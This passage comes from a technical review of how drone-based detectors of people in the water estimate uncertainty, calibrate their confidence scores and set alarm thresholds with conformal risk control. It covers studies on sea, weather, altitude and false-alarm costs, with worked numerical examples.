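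The drone's computer could also run the repeated passes only on suspicious spots. A 3,840-by-2,160 frame has about 20 times as many pixels as a 640-by-640 crop, so ten passes over one crop take roughly half as much computation as one pass over the whole frame. This would give a better uncertainty estimate for each possible sighting, but it wouldn't help find a swimmer if the normal pass drew no box around them.

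### Recognising unfamiliar inputs in a single pass

Evidential methods train the network to output an amount of evidence for each class as well as a score. In a common version with two classes, the score for "person" is (evidence for person + 1)/(total evidence + 2). With 18 units of evidence for "person" and none for "background", the score is 19/20, or 0.95. With 180 and 9 units, the score is also about 0.95, but it is based on about ten times as much evidence. With no evidence, the score is 0.5. These methods need only one pass through the network, but Müller and colleagues note that they require special training objectives or changes to the network, so an engineer can't simply add them to a finished detector.

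Density methods record where the training examples lie in the network's internal feature space and measure how far a new input is from them. A related check, the energy score, uses the size of the network's raw outputs. Suppose the outputs for "boat" and "buoy" are 10 and 7 for one image, and 3 and 0 for another. The usual conversion to scores uses only the difference between outputs, so both images get 0.95 for "boat". The energy score instead uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the outputs, which is 10.05 for the first image and 3.05 for the second. A low value suggests that the image is unlike the training data.

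These checks take little time, but they only measure how unfamiliar an object is, and an unfamiliar object may well be a person, especially if the training data contained few people floating face down. A system that discards unfamiliar detections to reduce false alarms could therefore discard the casualty. It should instead send those detections to an operator or trigger a closer look.

### Evidence from the sea

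The 2023 study by Becktor and colleagues at DTU was an early test of these ideas on maritime images. They wanted better labels for an autonomous ferry in Denmark and used a classifier that labels images of single objects, rather than a detector that searches a scene. Their SHIPS dataset has about 11,000 training images in seven classes, mostly vessels. People and kayaks share the class "Human / Kayak", which makes up 7% of the training images.

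The classifier was right 97.6% of the time on SHIPS. To test whether it could recognise unfamiliar inputs, Becktor and colleagues mixed in pictures of textures, house numbers and general scenes, and set a threshold that accepted 95% of the maritime images. The plain network also accepted 54.7% of the unrelated pictures. A method that combines the energy score with artificial outliers during training reduced this to 32.3%. Ten dropout passes, which take more computation, reduced it only slightly further, to 30.6%. Dropout was more useful for finding mistakes on familiar classes, where the mutual information was about seven times as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

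Another technique, logit normalization, limits the influence of large raw outputs during training. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small everyday images, adding it cut the share of unrelated pictures that the combined method accepted from 22.9% to 11.9%. On SHIPS the share rose to 76.3%, worse than the plain network, even though the model was still accurate and, according to Becktor and colleagues, well calibrated. They suspect the cause is the small, uneven dataset, which has few and highly varied images of buoys and people. Any dataset of people in the water is likely to have the same weakness. The test was also easy, because unrelated pictures such as house numbers look much less like a swimmer than seaweed does.

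Costa, Sobien and colleagues (2024) later applied dropout to ship wakes in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data Fusion Classifier for Ship-Wake Detection*. Kuhn, Schweizer and Brockt-Haßauer (2025), in *Uncertainties in Iceberg Detection from Satellite Data*, had to treat their iceberg model as a black box because partners in an EU project had supplied it, so they couldn't switch on dropout or train more copies. A rescue service that buys a finished detector could face the same problem.

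They therefore trained a second network to predict the first one's errors. It receives the image and the first network's output, and estimates the size of the error at every pixel. They compared this with 30 passes of dropout, using a publicly available segmentation model whose internals they could access. They tested both methods on 481 satellite images of ice and 1,359 drone images of possible landing sites.

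On the icebergs, dropout marked 24.8% of the wrong pixels as uncertain and the error model marked 23.0%, averaged over all possible cut-offs. On the landing sites, dropout marked 27.3% and the error model marked 55.0%. The error model also marked more correct pixels as uncertain, so its overall agreement with the true errors was lower on both datasets (81.5% against 89.3% on the icebergs). The extra caution may still be worthwhile in a search, but Kuhn and colleagues consider the ice data too small and unbalanced for firm conclusions. White clouds were the main difficulty in the ice images, much as whitecaps are for a drone.

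Unlike the box-based methods, an error model gives a value for every pixel, so it could in principle mark water where the detector drew no box but often makes mistakes, such as the edge of a patch of glare. None of these studies has shown this for swimmers. A buyer would also need their own labelled footage, since suppliers rarely include their training images.

### From simulation to a real arena

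The clearest recent example of a calibration measure improving for the wrong reason comes from rescue robotics on land. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) tested two models for a four-legged robot that recognises terrain in disaster areas. The test images were 52 computer renderings of one arena and 72 photographs of the same arena built for real.

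One model, a brain-inspired network called BCPNN, sorted small image patches into ground, grass, gravel or wood. The other, a YOLO model, outlined objects and surfaces from nine classes. Argüello Ron and colleagues scored BCPNN on thousands of patches, and it had to label every one. They scored YOLO only on the pixels it labelled, and only where the true surface was grass, gravel or wood.

BCPNN was badly overconfident in both settings. Its accuracy fell from 60.4% to 58.1% on the real images, and its ECE rose from 0.385 to 0.403. The rise in ECE could be due to chance. When Argüello Ron and colleagues resampled individual patches, the 95% interval for the change was 0.005 to 0.032. When they resampled whole images, which accounts for the similarity of patches from the same image, the interval was −0.022 to 0.059, which includes zero.

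YOLO's better scores on the real images cover only a small set of easy pixels. Its ECE fell from 0.448 in simulation to 0.035 and its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 98.5%, but its emission coverage, the share of pixels it labelled, fell from 6.0% to 1.0%. Lowering the threshold would not have recovered the missing labels, because it was already 0.001. Part of the change may also come from a different mix of labels. In simulation, 87% of the labelled pixels belonged to a rescue-specific class that the scoring never counted as correct terrain, compared with 58% on the real images.

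Argüello Ron and colleagues then fitted corrections on separate simulated images and applied them unchanged to the real ones:

| Model | Correction | ECE, simulated | ECE, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCPNN | none | 0.385 | 0.403 |
| BCPNN | temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| BCPNN | Platt scaling | 0.046 | 0.073 |
| BCPNN | isotonic regression | 0.044 | 0.071 |
| YOLO | none | 0.448 | 0.035 |
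| YOLO | temperature scaling | 0.201 | 0.642 |
| YOLO | Platt scaling | 0.301 | 0.245 |
| YOLO | isotonic regression | 0.301 | 0.248 |

For BCPNN, isotonic regression cut the error on real images by 82%, and temperature scaling did slightly better. These corrections carried over because the network was overconfident in much the same way on simulated and real images. YOLO's scores on simulated images were far too high, so the fitted temperature of 19 lowered them sharply. On the real images, the few remaining labels had scores near 1 and were nearly always right. The same temperature must have reduced their average score to about 0.34, 0.64 below their accuracy.

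The study tested terrain classification by a ground robot in one arena, so its numbers don't transfer to swimmers. It also left out dropout and ensembles. But the same problem could easily occur at sea. On a dull day, a detector trained on bright summer footage might draw boxes only on the most obvious swimmers, and its calibration would look excellent. Counting labelled pixels wouldn't expose the problem, because even a perfect detector labels only a few pixels when only a head is visible. The test has to measure the share of people who get a box.

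The change in the images was easy to detect. A simple classifier that used only the average and spread of the red, green and blue values in each image distinguished simulated images from real ones almost perfectly, with a ranking score of 0.999 out of 1. A drone could run a similar check on every frame with very little computation. However, the crew couldn't tell from such a warning how the scores had been affected, because the same change of setting barely affected one model's calibration and completely altered the other's.

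### Weather and altitude

Road research has tested detector calibration in bad weather more directly. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime street images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness without any adaptation. Night was the hardest condition for all five. For three of them, the results were:

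| Detector | ECE, clear day | ECE, night | Miss rate for people, clear day | Miss rate for people, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

YOLO11m missed far more people at night than by day, yet its calibration error fell slightly. Its precision for people was 75% by day and 74% by night, so an operator who saw only the reported boxes would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Mahin and colleagues' conclusion that YOLO detectors give more reliable confidence in bad weather is true only of the boxes the detectors report. Using it to declare an area empty would be dangerous, because it doesn't account for people the detectors miss.

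The ranking of the detectors is less certain. DETR's average precision was only 0.28 even on clear days, which suggests that it needed longer training, and Kuzucu and colleagues found that too little training alone can spoil calibration. YOLO's very low errors may also come partly from its many boxes with scores near zero. The clear and bad-weather images came from different datasets, so the comparison mixes weather with changes of camera and place. A change of place alone can make a detector perform worse, as happened with a Finnish detector at a lake that was not in its training data.

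Fog has a similar effect on drone detection, a task closer to spotting a small object against a plain background. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) added simulated fog of increasing density to images of drones. From the fourth level on, the ordinary detector made no confident correct detections. The remaining boxes still fitted their targets well, with an average IoU of about 0.75 at every level. A detector trained with fog kept many of its confidence scores near 0.8 at every level. Training on bad weather therefore preserved detections that no later correction could have restored, at least in simulated fog.

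*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from two earlier studies. When Oksuz and colleagues tested a driving detector on a new dataset, most of its errors at the chosen threshold were misses. Kuzucu and colleagues found that isotonic regression improved calibration in fog, but the bounding boxes still fitted less well than in clear weather. Both groups set their thresholds on data like the training data, which gives no guarantee about the miss rate once conditions change.

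There is less evidence on altitude, and most of it concerns accuracy. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that standard detectors perform 30% to 50% worse on aerial photographs than on ground-level ones. *TDBench* (2025) varied the height of a simulated camera from 5 to 150 m above vehicles. Accuracy generally fell with height. It was highest at 5 m for bicycles and motorcycles but at 15 m for trucks and buses, probably because large vehicles don't fit in the picture from lower down. Neither paper shows whether a detection with a score of 0.8 is as likely to be correct at 120 m as at 30 m.

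SeaDronesSee could help answer that question for people in the water, but 3,172 high-resolution images in its training and validation sets have no recorded altitude, according to *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025). The size of familiar boats suggests that most were taken from above 200 m. A tester would have to estimate the altitude for each of these images or leave out much of the high-altitude footage.

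A drone team could fit a separate correction for each combination of height band and sea state, but each correction would then rely on few detections. With four height bands and three sea states, 1,000 held-out detections leave about 83 per combination, with perhaps a dozen near any given score. Broader groups give more stable corrections but hide more of the differences between conditions. For each condition, the team also needs footage in which it knows where every person is, including people the detector missed.

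## Setting the alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee

The simplest way to set an alarm threshold is to choose the highest one that misses no more than, say, 5% of the people in held-out footage. This slightly understates the risk of missing someone new, because the team chose the threshold to suit the people in that footage. Conformal methods correct for this with a small margin. They limit the expected miss rate for the next person, whatever the detector and however badly calibrated its scores, as long as that person comes from the same conditions as the people in the footage.

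The original method, conformal prediction, turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a classifier names objects in the water, and the team wants the right name in the set 95% of the time. The team runs the classifier on a calibration set, labelled data not used in training, and finds the score that about 95% of the true classes reached. For a new object, the set contains every class with at least that score. It might contain only "buoy" when the classifier is confident, and "buoy, person, bird" when it is unsure. The guarantee doesn't make the set useful, since a set can include the right class simply by listing every class, as happened in the simulation-to-real study of terrain recognition.

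Conformal prediction limits how often a set of predicted answers leaves out the right one. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) extended it to any bounded loss that can't rise as the system becomes more cautious. The share of people a drone misses is such a loss, because lowering the alarm threshold can add detections but never removes one.

### The rule for choosing the threshold

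Conformal risk control needs a loss for each calibration case. In the simplest version, a case is one person, and the loss is 1 if no box on that person reaches the threshold and 0 if one does. The team sets a limit α on the expected loss and picks the highest threshold for which

(total loss on the calibration cases + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *n* is the number of cases and *B* is the largest possible loss for one case, here 1. The added *B* and the added case stand for the next person. Nobody knows yet whether the drone will find them, so the rule counts them as missed.

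With 199 independent cases and a limit of 5%, the threshold may miss at most nine people, because (9 + 1)/200 is 0.05 and (10 + 1)/200 is 0.055. To find this threshold, the team records the highest score of any box on each person, sorts the 199 scores and takes the tenth lowest, which misses the nine people with lower scores.

If nothing sets the next person apart from the other 199, the next person's score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. This proof doesn't depend on how the detector works or what its scores mean.

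The same formula gives a minimum number of cases. Even a threshold that misses nobody leaves 1/(*n* + 1) on the left-hand side, so a 5% limit needs at least 19 cases and a 1% limit at least 99. Relying on so few cases is risky because the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, and the team has only one. With 19 cases, the threshold is the score of the person who was hardest to detect, and there is a 14% chance that the true miss rate is above 10%. With 199 cases, there is still about a 10% chance that it is above 7%.

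If an image shows several people, the loss can be the share of them that the detector misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a similar loss on medical images, the share of a polyp's pixels that a model failed to mark. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the average loss on new images was 9.87%, so the rule was hardly more cautious than necessary. But an average over images gives an image of one swimmer as much weight as an image of a whole capsized crew. If a detector finds the only swimmer in each of nine images and misses all ten people in another, the average loss is 10%, although it missed ten of 19 people.

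The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the next case would be equally probable in any order. Video easily breaks this condition, because 199 frames of one swimmer reveal very little about how visible the next one will be. A team can instead treat a whole pass over one person as a single case and use the highest score from any frame, but then it needs 199 separate passes, preferably over different people on different days. The public datasets are too small for that. If each person counts as one case, the roughly 20 test subjects in SeaDronesSee barely meet the minimum for a 5% limit, and MOBDrone has only two divers.

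Exchangeability can fail badly in searches on land. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) recounts a test by Manzini and Murphy on 18,759 drone frames from a real wilderness search. They used an anomaly detector and a person detector trained on HERIDAL, a set of aerial images from mountain search exercises. Neither produced a useful lead, and the person detector missed members of the search team while labelling bushes, rocks and branches as people. A threshold calibrated on the exercise images would have had a valid proof, but its guarantee would not have applied to that search because the two sets of images were not exchangeable.

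### Which errors the guarantee covers

A conformal guarantee applies only to the quantity being calibrated, and many methods for detectors calibrate something other than missed people. For example, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, put margins around the predicted corners of each box. A box has four coordinates, so they allow each a quarter of the error limit, which keeps the total within the limit however the four errors are related. They also widen the margins for boxes with higher estimated uncertainty. On three driving datasets, this raised the overlap with the true boxes by up to 19% over fixed margins, and the margins contained the true corners at least as often.

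Margins like these help a car judge where a pedestrian's body ends, but a swimmer the detector missed has no box to widen and no list of classes to extend. A guarantee on the boxes, like good calibration, can therefore hold even when the detector misses most of the swimmers. Widening the boxes until they also cover the missed people fails on any image without a box. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that a study of railway signals tried this and could not meet its error limit with two of its three detectors.

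A guarantee on the score threshold covers missed people. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, calibrate the threshold first and then the margins and class sets for the boxes that pass it. They used 2,500 everyday photographs for calibration and another 2,500 for testing, and set the limit for the threshold step at 2%. The measured loss for a DETR detector was 1.8% or 1.9%, and the detector kept an average of 19 or 26 boxes per image, depending on how they defined the loss. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* repeated the experiment with a YOLO detector and got nearly the published number of boxes, 11.5 per image against 11.7. The margins were much smaller than published, probably because the public code rescales boxes wrongly when it processes several images at once.

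The losses in this threshold step have two serious faults for a search at sea. First, they compare the number of boxes with the number of objects and ignore where the boxes are, as Andéol and colleagues acknowledge. If the detector boxes a buoy but misses the only swimmer in the frame, the loss is zero. Second, an image without any objects has a loss of zero, so empty frames lower the average loss. In a calibration set of 1,000 frames, of which 900 show empty sea and 100 show one swimmer each, a 5% limit would allow the detector to miss 49 of the 100 swimmers, since (49 + 1)/1,001 is just under 0.05. A drone team should therefore calibrate only on cases with a person and count a hit only if the box is close to that person.

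In the later steps, the loss can rise as the system becomes more cautious, because a lower threshold lets in extra boxes and one of them may replace a better box as a person's nearest match. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their rule can then exceed its limit by a wide margin. Andéol and colleagues avoid this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any lower one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the original rule still roughly keeps to its limit if the calibration set is large compared with the number of thresholds tried.

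The share of alarms that are false also moves up and down as the threshold falls. It varies so much that the worst-case replacement generally fails, so Andéol and colleagues give no guarantee about false alarms.

No one appears to have published a test of a conformal threshold for detecting people in the water. The closest aerial work is *The Uncertain Object* (Copley, Finlay and Hiett, 2024), which applies conformal methods to a YOLO detector on aerial and satellite images for military surveillance. It outlines how to guarantee a limit on the percentage of objects the detector misses. The best evidence on how many more false alarms such a guarantee causes comes from fire detection and driving.

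### The price in false alarms

A fire alarm only has to decide whether an image shows fire or smoke, and the exact position of a box doesn't matter. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, used the highest box score in each image as its alarm score. The threshold came from the images with fire or smoke in one half of a 4,306-image test set, and the other half served to measure the errors. The results are averages over 200 random splits:

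| Detector | Miss limit | Miss rate achieved | False alarm rate on images without fire or smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 10% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| YOLOv8n | 5% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| YOLOv8n | 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% |
| YOLOv5s | 10% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| YOLOv5s | 5% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 1% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

At a fixed threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. Calibrating the detectors to stay within the 5% limit lowered the typical threshold to 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s. A buyer who switched detectors but kept the old threshold would change the miss rate without knowing it.

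Lowering the miss limit from 5% to 1% multiplied the false alarms by four or five, so choosing a limit means weighing misses against false alarms. If a drone had YOLOv8n's rates over empty sea, about 1,240 of the 54,000 frames in a half-hour flight would contain a false alarm at the 5% limit, and nearly 5,000 would at the 1% limit. The operator would face fewer separate alarms than this, because many of these frames would be successive views of the same patch of glare.

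Part of this increase comes from fire and smoke images that are almost impossible to catch. The lowest-scoring ones had no box, even with the minimum score at 0.001. Sandireddy also tried ignoring boxes that covered less than 0.1% of the image, assuming they were mostly noise. At the 1% limit, this raised the false alarm rate to 19.1% for YOLOv8n and 21.9% for YOLOv5s. Some images showed only a small, distant fire, and the threshold had to drop almost to zero to include them. In a 1,920-by-1,080 frame, 0.1% is about 45 by 45 pixels, so the same filter on a drone would discard nearly every swimmer.

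The calibration and test images were exchangeable by design because each random split drew both from the same collection. The study confirms that the rule works when its assumption holds, but does not show what would happen with a new camera or in a different season.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a preprint on work still in progress, tests detection thresholds in bad weather and at night. It counts an object as found only if a box of the right class overlaps it, and it limits the miss rate to 20%. On real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all four missed 25.1% of the objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. On a second driving dataset, a threshold set on images from clear days missed 28%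 to 36% of the objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought the miss rate within 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image.

No operator could check 117 boxes in every frame, even though this limit allowed the detector to miss one object in five. A stricter limit may be impossible to meet. In the same study, 11% to 18% of the objects had no matching box even at the lowest score the detector would output, so no threshold could have met a 5% limit. Likewise, if ten of the 199 people in the worked example have no box at any score, no threshold can keep the misses to the nine permitted, and the team needs a better detector or a higher limit.

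In darkness, a detector can miss every person whatever the threshold. *AegisBench* (2026) tested detectors of three designs on two sets of search-and-rescue images from land, both collected in calm, clear, well-lit conditions. In low light, recall fell to zero for all three designs on both sets at every threshold, and real night images from drones gave nearly the same result.

### A 5% average that hides a 32% miss rate

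Suppose a detector finds 98% of people in calm water and 68% in whitecaps, and that 90% of the calibration cases have calm water and 10% have whitecaps. Its average recall is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95, so it exactly meets a 5% miss limit. But on a day with whitecaps, it misses 32% of people. The whitecap cases account for 3.2 of the 5 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds of the missed people.

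The guarantee still holds because it covers the average over calm and rough days. But the sea usually stays the same throughout a search flight, so the 98% on other days doesn't help a crew looking for someone in whitecaps. The guarantee on the average also fails if rough water accounts for a larger share of accidents than of the calibration footage. If half of the people who go overboard do so in whitecaps, the average miss rate is 17%.

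Sandireddy's results show a mild version of this problem. The detectors met the 5% limit overall, but they caught only 91.8% and 91.4% of the images with smoke but no flames. Near-perfect results on images with both made up the difference. Faint smoke is often the earliest sign of a fire, so the detectors fell short on the images that matter most for an early warning.

The direct remedy is to calibrate each condition separately, as the driving study did for each kind of weather. The 5% limit then applies to whitecaps on their own. But if only 20 of the calibration cases have whitecaps, there can be no misses among them, because one miss would give (1 + 1)/21, or 9.5%. The threshold has to drop to the lowest score among the 20 people, and if the detector drew no box around one of them, no threshold meets the limit. With four height bands and three sea states, a team would need at least 228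 cases to meet a 5% limit in every combination and at least 1,188 to meet a 1% limit.

The crew also has to know which condition it is in. In the driving study, camera images alone were not enough to recognise fog reliably. A ship's crew can usually judge the sea state without the drone, and if they are unsure, the drone can use the lowest of the candidate thresholds. This satisfies the limit in every condition with a calibrated threshold, but it causes more false alarms in conditions where a higher threshold would have been enough.

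Thresholds can be calibrated in the same way for each class, including separately for people with life jackets (floaters) and without them (swimmers). Floaters are easier to detect, so a pooled threshold can meet its limit overall but not for swimmers. A ship that reports someone overboard often knows whether they were wearing a life jacket, so the drone crew could choose the right threshold before launch. In driving experiments by Ries and colleagues, calibrating box margins by class improved coverage and hardly widened them.

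Finer groups make the guarantee more specific to the person in the water, but Andéol and colleagues note that no method can guarantee a limit for each individual case without further assumptions about the data.

### Adjusting to conditions that the footage doesn't match

If the team knows how the search will differ from the calibration footage, it can weight the calibration cases to match. In the whitecap example, suppose whitecaps make up 10% of the calibration cases but half of the expected searches. Each whitecap case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each calm case gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weighted miss rate at the old threshold is 17%, so the rule lowers the threshold until the weighted average is 5% or less.

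Weighting makes the result less precise because it now depends heavily on a few cases. The 200 weighted cases give about as much precision as 72 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares). The new guarantee is still an average over calm water and whitecaps, and weighting can't correct for conditions missing from the footage.

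Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that such weighting also requires the ratio between the old and new conditions to be known or very accurately estimated, and images that look the same to mean the same thing in both. A looser method gives less weight to calibration cases that seem unlike the current conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that, in a simulation with sudden changes, this cut the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a limit of 20%. However, the guarantee includes a penalty for the remaining mismatch, and in practice nobody knows how large that penalty is.

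Gibbs and Candès take another route and adjust the system as results come in. Their method keeps a working limit, which starts at the target, and changes it after every case:

new working limit = old working limit + γ × (target − error)

The error is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and the step size γ is 0.005 in Gibbs and Candès's experiments. With a target of 5%, each miss lowers the working limit by 0.475 percentage points, which makes the system more cautious, and each hit raises it by 0.025 points, so 19 hits cancel one miss. If misses become more frequent than one in 20, the working limit falls until the rate recovers, whatever caused the change. Gibbs and Candès tested this on share prices, where the next day's market shows whether a forecast was right. Unlike a fixed limit, their method kept close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis.

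A search drone rarely gets that kind of answer. The operator checks each alarm and learns whether a person is there, but nobody learns that the detector missed someone unless another crew later finds the person in water the drone has already covered. The confirmed results are therefore nearly all hits, and each hit makes the system less cautious. Counting every frame without an alarm as a success would be worse. After 200 such frames, less than seven seconds of video, the working limit would double from 5% to 10%, even if a swimmer had been in view the whole time.

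The guarantee is also too long-term for a single search. With these settings, the average miss rate is guaranteed to be within 191/*T* of the target after *T* known outcomes, so getting within five percentage points takes 3,820 outcomes. A step ten times larger would reduce this to 400 but make the threshold swing more widely. Gibbs and Candès also derived a bound for shorter periods, but it rests on strong assumptions, including that the size of the shift is known. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) says that none of these assumptions can reasonably be expected to hold in practice and develops a version without them. That version still needs known outcomes to learn from. A rescue service could supply some by setting out floating dummies at known positions on training flights, but at 20 dummies per flight, 3,820 outcomes would take 191 flights.

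## Weighing a missed person against a false alarm

Conformal methods keep the miss rate below a limit, but the team still has to choose the limit, and a lower one causes more false alarms. In decision theory, the team makes this choice by assigning each kind of error a number for how bad it is.

Suppose a detection has a probability *p* of being a person. Ignoring it has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

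*p* > C_false/(C_false + C_miss)

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gave the standard account of this rule for machine learning. Doctors had a version much earlier, which *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces to Pauker and Kassirer. The threshold is 0.5 if both errors are equally bad, and 1/1,001, or about 0.001, if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. In the second case, the crew should check a speck even if 998 out of 1,000 such specks are foam.

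This version of the rule assumes that a correct alarm prevents all the harm of a miss. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example in which an undetected disease has a harm of 95, a detected one 15 and an unnecessary treatment 5. Detection prevents a harm of 80 rather than 95, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or 0.059, instead of 0.05. The difference can be larger at sea. If a person has a 60% chance of surviving when the drone finds them now and a 40% chance when a boat finds them later, a miss loses a fifth of a life on average. If a lost life counts 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, a miss then counts 200 times as much, and the threshold rises from about 0.001 to 0.005.

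The rule needs probabilities, not just rankings, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if the score is calibrated and the crew has nothing else to go on, applying the rule directly to the score is the best possible strategy.

With a threshold of 0.001, calibration matters most among very low scores, which the standard measures barely test. D-ECE usually excludes scores below 0.30, and even without that cut-off, ten equal-width bins would put every score below 0.1 in the same bin. Suppose boxes scored 0.0005 are people 0.5% of the time. The gap of 0.0045 hardly affects the ECE, but the crew would discard boxes whose probability of being a person is five times the threshold.

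Checking such low scores directly takes a lot of footage. Among 10,000 boxes that each have a true probability of 0.001 of containing a person, a tester would expect to find ten people but could easily find from 4 to 17. Someone would also have to decide what each box shows.

A team can avoid the calibration problem by choosing the threshold that gives the lowest weighted total of misses and false alarms on held-out footage, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes. That threshold then depends on the mix of people and empty water in the footage. If a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, finding one more person justifies up to 1,000 more false alarms, so a few people who are hard to see can determine the threshold. If the footage contains little empty water, a very low threshold will seem to add almost no false alarms.

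### Low thresholds on Finnish lakes

Taipalmaa, Raitoharju and colleagues (2024), in *On Automatic Person-in-Water Detection for Marine Search and Rescue Operations*, tested how the choice of threshold affects the detection of people in the water. They filmed swimmers at four lake and sea sites near Turku in southwest Finland between June and mid-September 2020. The drone's camera pointed straight down from heights of up to 120 m. Each of the dataset's more than 72,000 frames shows a swimmer. The researchers put each video clip entirely in either the training set or the test set, and kept one lake, Littoinen, out of both as an unfamiliar environment.

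Taipalmaa and colleagues argue for low confidence thresholds because a miss can be fatal, whereas rescuers can check a false alarm fairly easily as long as there aren't too many. They also accept boxes with an IoU of only 0.1, since a badly placed box still leads rescuers to the person, who is drifting anyway. A small YOLOv4 detector had more than three times as many misses at a confidence threshold of 0.9 as at 0.1. Precision at 0.1 was still 0.888, or about one false box for every eight correct ones. They advise against choosing a detector by average precision, because the one with the highest score may do well at high thresholds but miss more people at the low thresholds rescuers need.

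The precision of 0.888 is a poor guide to a real search, in which most frames show empty water. With one swimmer per frame, it means at most about one false box in every eight frames. At that rate, a half-hour flight of 54,000 frames would produce up to 6,800 false boxes. The test included no empty water, so the true rate there could be higher or lower. A threshold of 0.1 is also not especially low. If the scores were calibrated, it would suit a crew that considers a miss only nine times as bad as a false alarm.

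To keep the detector fast enough for a drone, Taipalmaa and colleagues shrank each frame to a quarter of its width and height. They had hoped to zoom in on faint detections in the small images, but from higher altitudes the detector found nothing in them, so no threshold could recover the missed people. They instead cut each full-size frame into 16 tiles and ran the detector on every tile, which greatly reduced misses but took 16 times as long. Adding enlarged images to the training data also helped and did not slow the detector down.

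Combining frames improved the results further. Taipalmaa and colleagues divided the videos into windows and counted a person as found if the detector drew a box around them in at least half of the frames. Longer windows reduced both misses and false alarms, and with tiling, long enough windows eliminated misses. In windows of 300 frames, or five seconds, the detector could skip nine out of ten frames without missing anyone. That would offset most of the extra computation that tiling needs.

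The result of zero misses rests on at most about 80 five-second windows, many of them from the same clips. The rule also works best when the swimmer stays in view. From 30 m, the image covers about 25 m along the flight path, so a drone flying at 10 m/s keeps a swimmer in view for 2.5 seconds. Even if the detector boxed the swimmer in every frame of the pass, it would only just meet the requirement of half the frames in a five-second window. A wave over the swimmer's head, or a window boundary halfway through the pass, would cause a miss. A search drone would need shorter windows or a threshold below half.

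At Littoinen, performance dropped sharply. Without tiling, the detector kept high precision but missed more people, while with tiling it still found most people but raised many false alarms. Both results used a threshold of 0.1, so the threshold alone did not guarantee few misses or few false alarms at a new lake. Littoinen is in the same part of Finland as the other sites, and Taipalmaa and colleagues expect much worse results in a different climate.

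### When more alarms find fewer people

Taipalmaa and colleagues conclude that the main aim should be to minimise misses while checking that the number of false alarms "does not explode". How many false alarms are too many depends on how long it takes to check them. Imagine a drone that needs 20 minutes to search a square kilometre, plus one minute for every false alarm. A person is somewhere in an area of 2 km², with every spot equally likely, and the drone has 44 minutes to find them:

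| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| False alarms per km² | 2 | 22 |
| Search time per km² | 22 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Area searched in 44 minutes | 2 km² | 1.05 km² |
| Chance of finding the person | 80% | 47% |

The lower threshold halves the miss rate but leaves nearly half of the area unsearched. With it, a drone needs about 75 minutes to reach an 80% chance of finding the person, compared with 44 minutes at the higher threshold. After 84 minutes, the drone using the lower threshold has covered the whole area and has a 90% chance of finding the person. By then, a drone using the higher threshold would be almost through a second pass. Its chance would be about 95% if misses on the two passes are independent, but would stay at 80% if the detector misses the person for the same reason both times, such as dark clothing.

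A crew that considered missing a person as bad as 1,000 false alarms would have chosen the lower threshold. Over the whole area, lowering the threshold adds 40 false alarms and a 10% chance of flagging the person, so about one in 400 of the extra alarms is real. That is well above the one in 1,001 needed to justify the extra alarms for this crew.

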